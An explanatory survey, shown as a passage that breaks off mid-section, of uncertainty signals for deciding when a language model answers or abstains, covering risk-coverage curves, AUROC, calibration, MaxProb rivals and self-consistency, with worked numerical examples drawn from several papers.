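# Uncertainty measures for deciding when a large language model should answer or abstain

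## What does it mean to let an uncertainty score decide whether a model answers?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce new text in reply to a question or an instruction. Its replies are fluent whether or not they are true, so readers often cannot tell from the wording whether an answer is right. One remedy, which doesn't change the model, is to compute a number for each question or answer and show the answer only if the number is high enough. Otherwise the system abstains, for example by printing "I don't know", hiding the answer or passing the question to a person.

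A number used to decide whether to release a model's answer is a *selection signal*. A model combined with a rule for releasing its answers is a system for *selective prediction*, or *selective generation* when the output is free text such as a summary or a translation. Withholding some answers lowers the error rate among the rest only if the signal tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and it does not add to the model's knowledge. Many candidate signals come from probabilities that the model already computes as it generates text.

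### Tokens, probabilities and samples

Language models write in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. If the question is $x$ and the answer consists of the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

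$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives probability 0.90 to the token "Can" and then 0.98 to "berra" (the numbers here are invented). The answer "Canberra" then has probability 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. The reply "The capital is Canberra" has five tokens, and if their probabilities are 0.30, 0.70, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.99, the product is only 0.19, although both replies are correct. The product measures how likely the model is to write that exact string, so each added token lowers it or leaves it unchanged. A high product also doesn't show that an answer is true, because a popular misconception can be a very probable string.

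*Sampling* means picking each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can yield a different answer each time. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the picking favors the more probable tokens. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20 at $T=1$ move to 0.94 and 0.06 at $T=0.5$, and to 0.67 and 0.33 at $T=2$. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. Sampling provides a second source of uncertainty signals besides the probabilities themselves, because one can ask the same question ten times and see how far the answers agree.

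### Five papers and their questions

Five papers from 2022 and 2023 proposed or tested these signals, on models that are now several generations old. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) tested *MaxProb*, the highest probability the model gives to any label, on BERT-base, a small model trained separately for each task. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied two measures on Anthropic's general-purpose models. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, and *P(IK)*, for "I know", is a trained prediction, from the question alone, of whether the model will answer correctly. *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to compare *length-normalised probability*, the geometric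 mean of an answer's token probabilities, with *self-consistency*, the share of sampled answers that agree with the most frequent one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) measured how far an input or output lies from the training data of summarisation and translation models. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) sampled answers from the open OPT models, grouped those with the same meaning and measured the spread over the groups, which it named *semantic entropy*.

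Two sets of questions recur in this research, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. TriviaQA holds quiz questions with short factual answers, such as "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?". Natural Questions holds questions that people typed into Google's search engine, with answers from Wikipedia. Si and colleagues used both sets "closed-book", without supporting passages, so GPT-3 had to rely on what it had retained from training. Kuhn and colleagues did the same with TriviaQA. The difficulty of a set depends on the model. When Si and colleagues scored GPT-3 by length-normalised probability, it answered 73.8% of TriviaQA and 40.5% of Natural Questions correctly. The largest OPT model that Kuhn and colleagues ran answered 50.6% of their TriviaQA sample correctly.

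The grading methods differed too. Si and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly. Kuhn and colleagues accepted any answer whose word overlap with the reference exceeded a fairly low threshold of 0.3 out of 1. Every measure below takes the labels "right" and "wrong" as given, and in most of these experiments the labels came from an automatic check of this kind.

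### A predictor and a selector

Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to an input $x$, $\kappa(x)$ for the selection signal and $\theta$ for a threshold. The system as a whole then behaves as follows:

$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \kappa(x) > \theta, \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the *predictor* and $g$ is the *selector*, the rule that compares $\kappa(x)$ with $\theta$. The signal $\kappa(x)$ can depend on the question alone, as P(IK) does, on the answer as well, or on extra samples that are not shown to the user. The threshold $\theta$ is the only part an operator can change after everything else is in place. Choosing it and working out what can be guaranteed about the result is a separate statistical problem.

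*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains $f$ and $g$ together in a network with a built-in option to reject, optimised for the share of inputs the user wants it to answer. Most of the signals in the five papers instead use an existing model without changing it. Anyone who uses a large model through a company's interface has little alternative.

The idea is far older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered machines that read printed characters, some worn or smudged, and allowed them to reject any character they could not identify. Chow defined the best machine as one that minimises either the expected loss, after the designer assigns a loss to each outcome, or the error rate at a fixed rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives a general relation between the error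 and rejection rates under the optimal rule.

The terms risk and coverage, as used today, come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), who studied in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* which combinations of the two a learner can achieve. They assumed an idealised setting where some rule in the learner's family of rules labels every input correctly. The learner can then avoid all error by keeping every rule that fits the training data and answering only where all of them agree. No other zero-error strategy has higher coverage. If the family is finite, the share of inputs the learner must reject shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Linear classifiers form an infinite family, and for some input distributions the learner must reject every input to guarantee zero error.

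El-Yaniv and Wiener also pointed out that this optimal selector does not come from thresholding a soft score, which they called the common heuristic. Practically all work on language models relies on that heuristic. The theorem does not show that this is a mistake, since nobody supposes that a language model meets the noise-free assumption, but the theory also does not guarantee that a threshold on one number is the best possible selector.

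### Coverage and risk

*Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those it answers. For $n$ questions, with $g(x_i)$ equal to 1 for a released answer and 0 for a withheld one, and $\ell_i$ equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g(x_i)}.$$

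Neither figure is informative without the other. A system that answers one easy question in a thousand may have no errors at all.

Suppose a model has answered ten questions, five correctly, and a signal has given the answers the scores in the table. Each row shows what happens if the threshold is just below that row's score, so that the system releases that answer and all those above it.

| Score | Answer | Coverage | Errors released | Selective risk |
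| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.85 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.80 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.70 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 60% | 2 | 33% |
| 0.50 | right | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 80% | 3 | 38% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 90% | 4 | 44% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 5 | 50% |

With no abstention, the error rate is 50%. A threshold of 0.65 releases five of the ten answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. This threshold withholds the right answer at 0.50 and releases the wrong answer at 0.85. Raising the threshold enough to withhold that wrong answer would also withhold the right answers at 0.80 and 0.70.

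Plotting the last column against the third gives the *risk-coverage curve*, which doesn't always rise smoothly. In the example, a threshold of 0.82 gives three answers at 33% risk, and lowering it to 0.65 gives more answers at a lower risk. With thousands of questions, the jumps mostly even out and risk usually rises with coverage.

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and smaller is better. In the example, the area is 0.27 if calculated as the average of the ten risks. A signal that ranked all five right answers above all five wrong ones would score 0.18, and one that ranked them at random would score 0.50 on average. The area cannot be zero here, because at full coverage the system must release the five wrong answers whatever their order. The area therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the signal's quality.

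The curve can be used to compare two signals on the same model. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One signal was the highest probability the network gave to any label. The other was how much the network's output varied when random parts of it were switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first signal and more than 20% with the second. The network's accuracy on the full test set was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from which 40% of the photographs were rejected under each signal.

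Summaries and translations are rarely just right or wrong, so Ren and colleagues replaced risk with average quality, scored by human raters or an automatic metric, and plotted it against the share of inputs on which the system abstains. This reverses both axes of the risk-coverage curve, so with a good signal, average quality rises early as abstention increases.

The same terms apply to recent systems. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) had one model defend an answer while a second model challenged it, and released the answer only if the second accepted it and the first had never changed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as defender and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as challenger, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, coverage was 77% and 84.2% of the released answers were right, a selective risk of 15.8%. With GPT-5.4 and its smaller sibling GPT-5.4-mini, coverage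 was 43% and selective risk was 2.4%. The selector in these runs is a yes-or-no verdict with no threshold to adjust, so each pair of models gives one point on a risk-coverage plot. The two points can't be joined into a curve because they come from different models.

About 63% of the answers withheld in the GPT-5.4 run were correct, so abstention discarded many correct answers to reach that low risk. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the declined questions, which Sedoc and colleagues intend for a stronger model, more computation or a human reviewer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the answers accepted with weaker pairs of models were sometimes no more accurate than the rejected ones, or even less accurate. How well an uncertainty signal works therefore depends on the model and the set of questions.

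### AUROC

Work on free-text answers most often evaluates uncertainty scores by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random correct answer is scored as less uncertain than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5, and perfect separation of correct from wrong answers gives 1.

The example has $5 \times 5 = 25$ pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answers at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all five wrong ones. Those at 0.80 and 0.70 each score higher than four, because one wrong answer is at 0.85, and the one at 0.50 scores higher than three. The right answer therefore scores higher in $5+5+4+4+3 = 21$ pairs, and the AUROC is $21/25 = 0.84$. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers released against the share of wrong answers released as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0.65,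 those shares are 80% and 20%.

A lower uncertainty score should mean a more trustworthy answer, so AUROC should be the chance that a right answer has a lower score than a wrong one. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as the chance that the right answer has the higher uncertainty score, which would give a perfect uncertainty measure an AUROC of 0. This is a slip of wording, since they treat higher AUROC values as better and report 0.83 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA.

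The meaning of an AUROC also depends on which two groups are being separated. Kuhn and colleagues separate right answers from wrong ones. For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues separate questions that the model gets right in more than half of its sampled attempts from questions that it doesn't. Ren and colleagues report AUROCs for telling familiar inputs from inputs of another source. Those figures don't measure whether the output is correct, and an input from an unfamiliar source can still get a good translation.

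### Ranking and calibration

Coverage, risk and AUROC depend only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score in the example, so that they run from 0.475 down to 0.10, leaves the AUROC at 0.84. A threshold of 0.325 then releases the same five answers that 0.65 did before. Geifman and El-Yaniv based their 2017 method on this property, requiring only that a confidence score rank answers. The common complaint that a neural network's output is not a real probability therefore does not rule out using it to select answers.

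*Calibration* is a separate property, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Among answers that carry a score of 0.7, about 70% should be right. To check this one sorts the answers by score, cuts them into bins and compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers there. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap. With $B$ bins of equal size,

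$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\right|.$$

Kadavath and colleagues use ten such bins, but ten answers are too few for that, so this example uses two bins of five. The upper five answers have an average score of 0.84 and 80% are right, a gap of 0.04. The lower five average 0.40 and 20% are right, a gap of 0.20, so the ECE is 0.12. Halving the scores lowers the averages to 0.42 and 0.20, which changes the gaps to 0.38 and zero and raises the ECE to 0.19. With ten bins of one answer each, the original ECE would be 0.35 instead of 0.12. Because the ECE depends on the choice of bins, Si and colleagues report a second measure beside it.

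That measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant score of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The example's Brier score is 0.18, or 0.23 after halving. The measure needs no bins, and it depends on both ranking and calibration, so a bad value alone does not show which is at fault.

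A signal can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If all ten answers get a score of 0.5, the ECE is zero because half of them are right, but the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Real systems show a less extreme gap between calibration and discrimination. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and applied it to arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.928 but the Brier score was a poor 0.194. This version ranked the arithmetic problems nearly in the right order but gave them inaccurate probabilities. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC to 0.987 and cut the Brier score to 0.042.

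Ranking matters more than calibration when deciding whether to answer or abstain. Rescaling the scores cannot fix a bad ranking, while an operator with some labelled examples can find a workable threshold for badly scaled scores. Calibration becomes necessary when someone treats the score as a probability. A user may read "90% sure" on a screen, or an operator may derive a threshold from penalties, as Chow did. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.35 for abstaining and 0 for a right answer, answering has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability of being right exceeds 0.65. None of the halved scores exceeds 0.65, so a system that applied this rule to them would never answer.

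Kuhn and colleagues argue that calibration measures suit free text badly. A Brier score for a correct answer would require the total probability of every way to word it, such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and nobody can list them all. This objection is sound for scores that come from the probability of a string. Si and colleagues still computed ECE and Brier scores for such a score, which tests whether it works as a statement of confidence, regardless of what it is the probability of. The objection doesn't apply to P(True), where the model chooses between two fixed labels, or to an ordinary classifier. A classifier's labels are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to one, so the highest probability is a natural first candidate for a selection signal.

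## Does anything beat the model's highest probability on tasks with fixed answers?

A classifier computes a raw score for each label, the *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities. MaxProb is the largest of these probabilities and requires no extra computation. If the probabilities were the true ones, no other selector could achieve a lower risk at the same coverage, a result that Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) attribute to Chow in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. With the answers held fixed, another measure can therefore do better only where errors in the network's probabilities cause MaxProb to misrank the answers by how likely they are to be correct. Varshney and colleagues tested whether five other measures do better in practice.

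### The five rivals

*Dropout* is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves it on after training. The same input goes through the network 10 or 30 times, with different units off each time, and the software averages the resulting probabilities. Running 30 passes takes 30 times as much computation as running one.

*Label smoothing* is meant to discourage overconfidence by changing the training targets. Ordinary training pushes the network towards probability 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. With smoothing of strength 0.1 on a three-label task, the targets become about 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The selection signal is still MaxProb, but it comes from a differently trained network.

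The other three methods train a second model, a *calibrator*, on held-out examples to predict whether the first model's answer is right. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs are a few numbers, such as the lengths of the texts and the probabilities of the labels, along with the predicted label itself. For question answering, the inputs are the text length, the answer length and the five highest probabilities. The second calibrator is a random forest that takes the same inputs but learns a graded target $s$ instead of right or wrong:

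$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MaxProb} & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MaxProb} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

When MaxProb is 0.9, the target is 0.95 for a right answer and 0.05 for a wrong one. When MaxProb is 0.4, the targets are 0.70 and 0.30, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the forest's training. The third calibrator is another BERT-base model, which takes the full text as input instead of summary numbers.

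### What the tests found

The 17 datasets cover three tasks. In *inference*, the model labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. In *duplicate detection*, it labels two sentences as having the same meaning or not. In *extractive question answering*, it marks the part of a passage that answers a question. Varshney and colleagues trained BERT-base on one dataset at a time and tested it on new examples from that dataset (in-domain), on other datasets for the same task (out-of-domain) and on adversarial sets, which exploit known weaknesses. An adversarial pair for duplicate detection might be "Anna beat Ben" and "Ben beat Anna", which share every word but differ in meaning.

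Each score is the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100 and averaged from the appendix's figures over the models trained for that task. Lower is better, and the ten-answer example above would score 27. Dropout refers to the 30-pass version. Label smoothing has no entry for question answering because Varshney and colleagues considered it a method for classification only.

| Task and setting | MaxProb | Dropout | Label smoothing | Forest classifier | Forest regressor | BERT calibrator |
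| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference, in-domain | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Inference, out-of-domain | 31.1 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 30.3 | 38.1 |
| Inference, adversarial | 37.5 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 44.9 |
| Duplicates, in-domain | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Duplicates, out-of-domain | 36.1 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.5 | 34.3 | 39.0 |
| Duplicates, adversarial | 62.4 | 64.1 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.2 |
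| Questions, in-domain | 6.7 | 6.0 | – | 6.2 | 6.3 | 14.7 |
| Questions, out-of-domain | 46.7 | 44.4 | – | 45.9 | 45.9 | 60.3 |
| Questions, adversarial | 33.7 | 33.1 | – | 33.3 | 33.2 | 47.9 |

No other method beats MaxProb in every row, which supports the paper's main conclusion that none does so "consistently and considerably". Dropout and the forest classifier each beat it in six of the nine rows, mostly by less than two points. The tables don't show how much results vary across repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths could be noise.

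Several of the paper's more specific statements don't match its appendix. The headline gain from dropout on in-domain inference, 0.28, is for 10 passes, and the gain with 30 passes is 0.51. The paper puts the typical out-of-domain improvement at 0.08, but on inference data 30-pass dropout is 0.08 worse than MaxProb. On duplicates, its out-of-domain gain is substantial, at 8.1 points for the model trained on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. The paper also gives dropout's adversarial loss on duplicates as 1.76 in one place and 1.74 in another. The 1.76 is the 10-pass average over both duplicate-detection models, while the 1.74 is the 30-pass loss for only the model trained on the MRPC sentence pairs. The 30-pass average is 1.68.

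Varshney and colleagues also write that every method does worse than MaxProb on adversarial data. This holds for the inference averages, but the other method beats MaxProb in four of the five comparisons in the adversarial rows for questions and for the BERT calibrator on duplicates. The adversarial question set isn't among the 17 datasets that the paper lists. On adversarial duplicates, an area of 62 means an average error above 60% on a two-way choice, which is worse than tossing a coin, so none of the six signals would make that system usable, however they rank.

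### Why the rivals gain or lose

Varshney and colleagues explain dropout's losses on adversarial data by arguing that averaging helps only if the individual predictions are reasonably good. If most of the 30 thinned networks treat shared words as evidence of shared meaning, averaging them produces the same mistake with less variation. This explanation fits the duplicate-detection results but fits the inference results less well, because the model trained on MNLI had the lowest adversarial area of all, 28.4, and dropout still made it 0.8 worse. The paper has no experiment that isolates the cause.

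The forests' largest gain is easier to explain. It came on DNLI, a set of inference problems taken from dialogue, where the classifier cut the in-domain area from 7.36 to 3.88. The model was right 94% of the time when it predicted "entailment" and 91% when it predicted "contradiction", but only 76% when it predicted "neutral". MaxProb ignores which label was chosen, while the forest could learn to assign lower confidence to "neutral" predictions. Out of domain, the gain for the same model was only 1.2 points on an area of 53.6. The BERT calibrator could not use the predicted label this way, and Varshney and colleagues suggest that the texts the model gets wrong are too similar to those it gets right.

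Outside the adversarial rows of the table, label smoothing does about as well as MaxProb or better, but Xia and colleagues found that it consistently made selection worse on images. With an error limit of 1% on ImageNet, their smoothed networks had almost no coverage. They attribute this to the training gradients. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing of strength $\alpha$ with $K$ labels pushes the top logit down by an extra $\alpha(1 - 1/K)$ when the prediction is right, and up by $\alpha/K$ when it is wrong. For three labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 0.067 down and 0.033 up, which brings the top logits of right and wrong answers closer together. In their one small text experiment, on film reviews, smoothing lowered the overall error rate but worsened the area under the curve.

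The two findings can both be right, because the area also falls when a model answers better. Smoothing and dropout can change the answers as well as the scores, and Varshney and colleagues report only areas for them, so a smaller area could come from either change. The calibrators avoid this problem because they leave the answers unchanged. For large language models, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) similarly concludes that most of the apparent benefit of abstention training comes from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain.

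### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

The forest classifier came from Kamath, Jia and Liang's *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), which had reported a much larger benefit. They trained BERT-base on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a second dataset that neither the model nor the classifier had seen. The classifier's training data included 1,600 SQuAD examples and 1,600 from a third dataset, to represent unfamiliar material. Averaged over 20 pairings of datasets, the system could answer 56.1% of the questions at 80% accuracy with the classifier, compared with 48.2% with MaxProb. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 74.9%.

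The calibrator's advantage over MaxProb comes from mixing SQuAD questions with unfamiliar ones in the test. When all the questions came from one group, the advantage was close to zero. At a MaxProb of 0.6, about 80% of the answers to SQuAD questions were right, but only 45% of those to unfamiliar questions, so a single threshold lets through too many answers to unfamiliar questions. The calibrator could partly tell the two groups apart, for instance by passage length, and removing that input cut coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%.

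This largely explains why the two papers' results differ. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on in-domain examples and averaged the results of separate test sets, so they did not test a mixed stream of questions. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, even a calibrator trained only on SQuAD reached 53.7% coverage on the mixture. A calibrator should therefore help more than the table suggests when users ask both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Thirty-pass dropout did slightly better than the SQuAD-only calibrator, at 57.5%, and a calibrator that used dropout's outputs reached 60.0%. The variance across the passes gave only 24.5% by itself. Measuring directly how unfamiliar an input is requires other signals, such as distances between embeddings.

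### Answer letters in large models

These BERT models output a label or a stretch of the passage, so the results don't show how to score free text. Large models can do fixed-answer tasks without separate training. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the probability of the letter the model writes replaces MaxProb.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested how well the highest letter probability separates right from wrong answers, using 14 chat models and five multiple-choice datasets. The average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right. The probabilities overstated how likely the answers were to be right, but they ranked answers better in more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. The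 raw logit of the chosen letter usually did worse. Letting GPT-3.5 Turbo abstain, with a threshold set on 20 labelled questions, raised its score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions, where a right answer scored +1, a wrong one −2 and abstaining 0.

Part of that correlation is probably due to guessing. A lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one, so no signal computed from the model's output can separate them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) turns this into a ceiling. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$, the chance rate is $c$, and the model either knows the answer or guesses uniformly. It then knows a share $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

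$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}.$$

With four options, the AUROC ceiling is about 0.61 for a model that is 30% accurate and 0.98 for one that is 87% accurate. A low AUROC on a hard multiple-choice test may therefore reflect the model's low accuracy rather than a poor uncertainty signal.

Newer systems return a probability for each option directly, without generating text. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, Jev, on Spanish medical examination questions. A threshold of 0.90 kept about 76% of the answers, and 98.5% of those were right. On diagnostic case descriptions, with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses each, the same threshold kept 13 of 52 answers, and 11 were right. Thirteen answers is a small sample, but Jev's average confidence on these cases was also 16 percentage points above its accuracy. A threshold that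 works on examination questions may not work on real cases.

Reasoning before answering causes a different problem. If a model has already written that the answer must be C, the probability of the letter C mostly reflects how reliably the model repeats itself. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning first raised the probability of the chosen letter, especially when the letter was wrong, and produced more high-confidence errors. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same bias was an obstacle to its planned comparison of letter probabilities with stated confidence. Plaut and colleagues asked for the letter alone, so their results may not apply to the many current models that reason by default.

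MaxProb also fails on some questions that have no right answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a Qwen model that reads images and documents had a risk-coverage area of 0.48 to 0.51 with MaxProb, about the same as random abstention (0.50). The paper attributes this to unfamiliar inputs, but unanswerable questions may be difficult in themselves. Kamath and colleagues found that neither MaxProb nor their calibrator could identify such questions well, even when they closely resembled the training questions.

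### Newer rivals

Calibrators have improved since 2022 by reading the model's internal state. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (*The ACUTE Protocol*, 2026) trained random forests on the hidden activations of six open models, together with the answer's probability. They evaluated the forests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with a score that averages the value of the resulting decisions over different penalties for error and has a maximum of 1. The raw letter probability scored 0.72 and the forests up to 0.83. Rescaling the letter probability on labelled examples already gave 0.79, so more than half of the gain came from correcting the scale. The remaining 0.04 is better evidence than the full gain that the activations hold information MaxProb lacks. The method requires access to the model's internals.

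Bayesian training learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, then averages predictions over random draws from those ranges. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing all logits by one fitted number was often competitive with recent Bayesian methods on a standard multiple-choice test of calibration. That correction has little effect on which answers a system should withhold, which *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) confirmed for questions about photographs.

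Wieczorek and colleagues also directly measured coverage, the share of questions a model can answer within an error limit, using models that choose among 3,129 fixed answers. At an error limit of 1%, their largest model could answer 32.2% of the questions after ordinary training, 34.5% with 64-pass dropout and 37.1% with 64 draws from a Bayesian version. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three, so the gain came from better ranking. At a limit of 5%, the Bayesian version's lead over ordinary training shrank to 1.5 points. When the researchers mixed in harder questions from another dataset, coverage at the 1% limit fell by about the same number of points for each method, so the Bayesian version kept its lead. The researchers chose the thresholds for these coverage figures using the test questions themselves, which an operator could not do in advance.

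## How well do the probability of an answer and agreement among samples pick out correct answers?

MaxProb has no exact counterpart for a model that writes free text, because the model doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels. Two measures can replace it without further training. One is the probability of the answer, usually adjusted for length, and the other is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Si and colleagues compared the two on GPT-3 in 2022. Researchers have since questioned both the length adjustment and the assumption that an answer the model gives often is probably right.

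### The two scores

For an answer with $N$ tokens, the length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar p(s \mid x) = p(s \mid x)^{1/N} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\right).$$

The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities is the reciprocal of its perplexity, so ranking answers from highest mean to lowest is the same as ranking them from lowest perplexity to highest. Using this mean instead of the product normalises for length, which can reverse the order of two answers. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the geometric mean is 0.85. An answer with six tokens at 0.9 each has a product of 0.53 and a mean of 0.90, so it ranks above the shorter answer only after normalising.

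The mean can also hide a single low-probability token. Suppose a model answers a question with just a year, as one token of probability 0.3, so the normalised score is also 0.3. If the model puts the same year into a sentence with nine other tokens at 0.99 each, the product is 0.27 but the normalised score rises to 0.88, even though the year still has probability 0.3.

Self-consistency ignores token probabilities. The software samples $K$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, takes the most frequent one, $\hat a$, as the final answer, and uses its frequency as the score:

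$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = \hat a].$$

Si and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 0.7 and scored each answer by the share of samples that gave it, so an answer that appeared six times scored 0.6. This method works even when a company's API doesn't return probabilities, but it requires generating about ten times as much text. It also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. This is easy for names and dates but harder for sentences, where grouping answers by meaning helps.

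### What the scores achieved on GPT-3

Si and colleagues used code-davinci-002 because it had been the most accurate GPT-3 version on most datasets in their early trials. They tested it on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, again closed-book and with exact-match grading. HotpotQA questions require at least two steps of reasoning over different facts. The baseline, DPR-BERT, is a supervised system that retrieves passages and extracts an answer from them with a BERT model, so it had access to text that GPT-3 did not.

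The table gives the percentage of correct answers among those each system would release. "Probability" means length-normalised probability. Si and colleagues published self-consistency figures at reduced coverage only for Natural Questions (NQ).

| Dataset and score | 100% coverage | 50% coverage | 30% coverage | 20% coverage | 10% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ, DPR-BERT | 36.1 | 41.9 | 46.1 | 49.2 | 60.1 |
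| NQ, probability | 40.5 | 58.8 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 83.1 |
| NQ, self-consistency | 40.2 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| TriviaQA, probability | 73.8 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| HotpotQA, probability | 29.8 | 47.6 | 56.5 | 61.6 | 68.1 |

Both scores are useful but far from perfect. With a perfect ranking, about 81% of the released NQ answers would be right at half coverage. The probability score achieves about 45% of the possible improvement, and self-consistency about 54%. On HotpotQA, nearly a third of the answers in the most confident tenth are wrong.

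GPT-3 was more accurate than DPR-BERT at full coverage, which could explain part of its lead. To remove that advantage, Si and colleagues selected a subset of NQ on which DPR-BERT and GPT-3 (with either score) were both 35.0% accurate at full coverage. At 10% coverage, accuracy on this subset was 59.2% for DPR-BERT, 82.5% for GPT-3 with the probability score and 70.5% for GPT-3 with self-consistency. They write that DPR-BERT was more accurate on confident answers, but their figures show the reverse.

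On the full NQ set, GPT-3's probability score does better at 10% and 20% coverage, and its self-consistency score does better from 30% to 90%. Averaged over the ten coverage levels that Si and colleagues report, the two scores have similar selective risk, at 41.2% for probability and 40.5% for self-consistency. At full coverage, the most frequent of ten samples was slightly less accurate than the single answer on all three datasets.

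### Do ties explain the result at 10% coverage?

With ten samples, self-consistency can take only ten values, and every question on which all ten samples agree gets the same score. If those questions make up a fifth of the set, the most confident tenth is an arbitrary half of them, so accuracy should be about the same at 10% coverage as at 20%.

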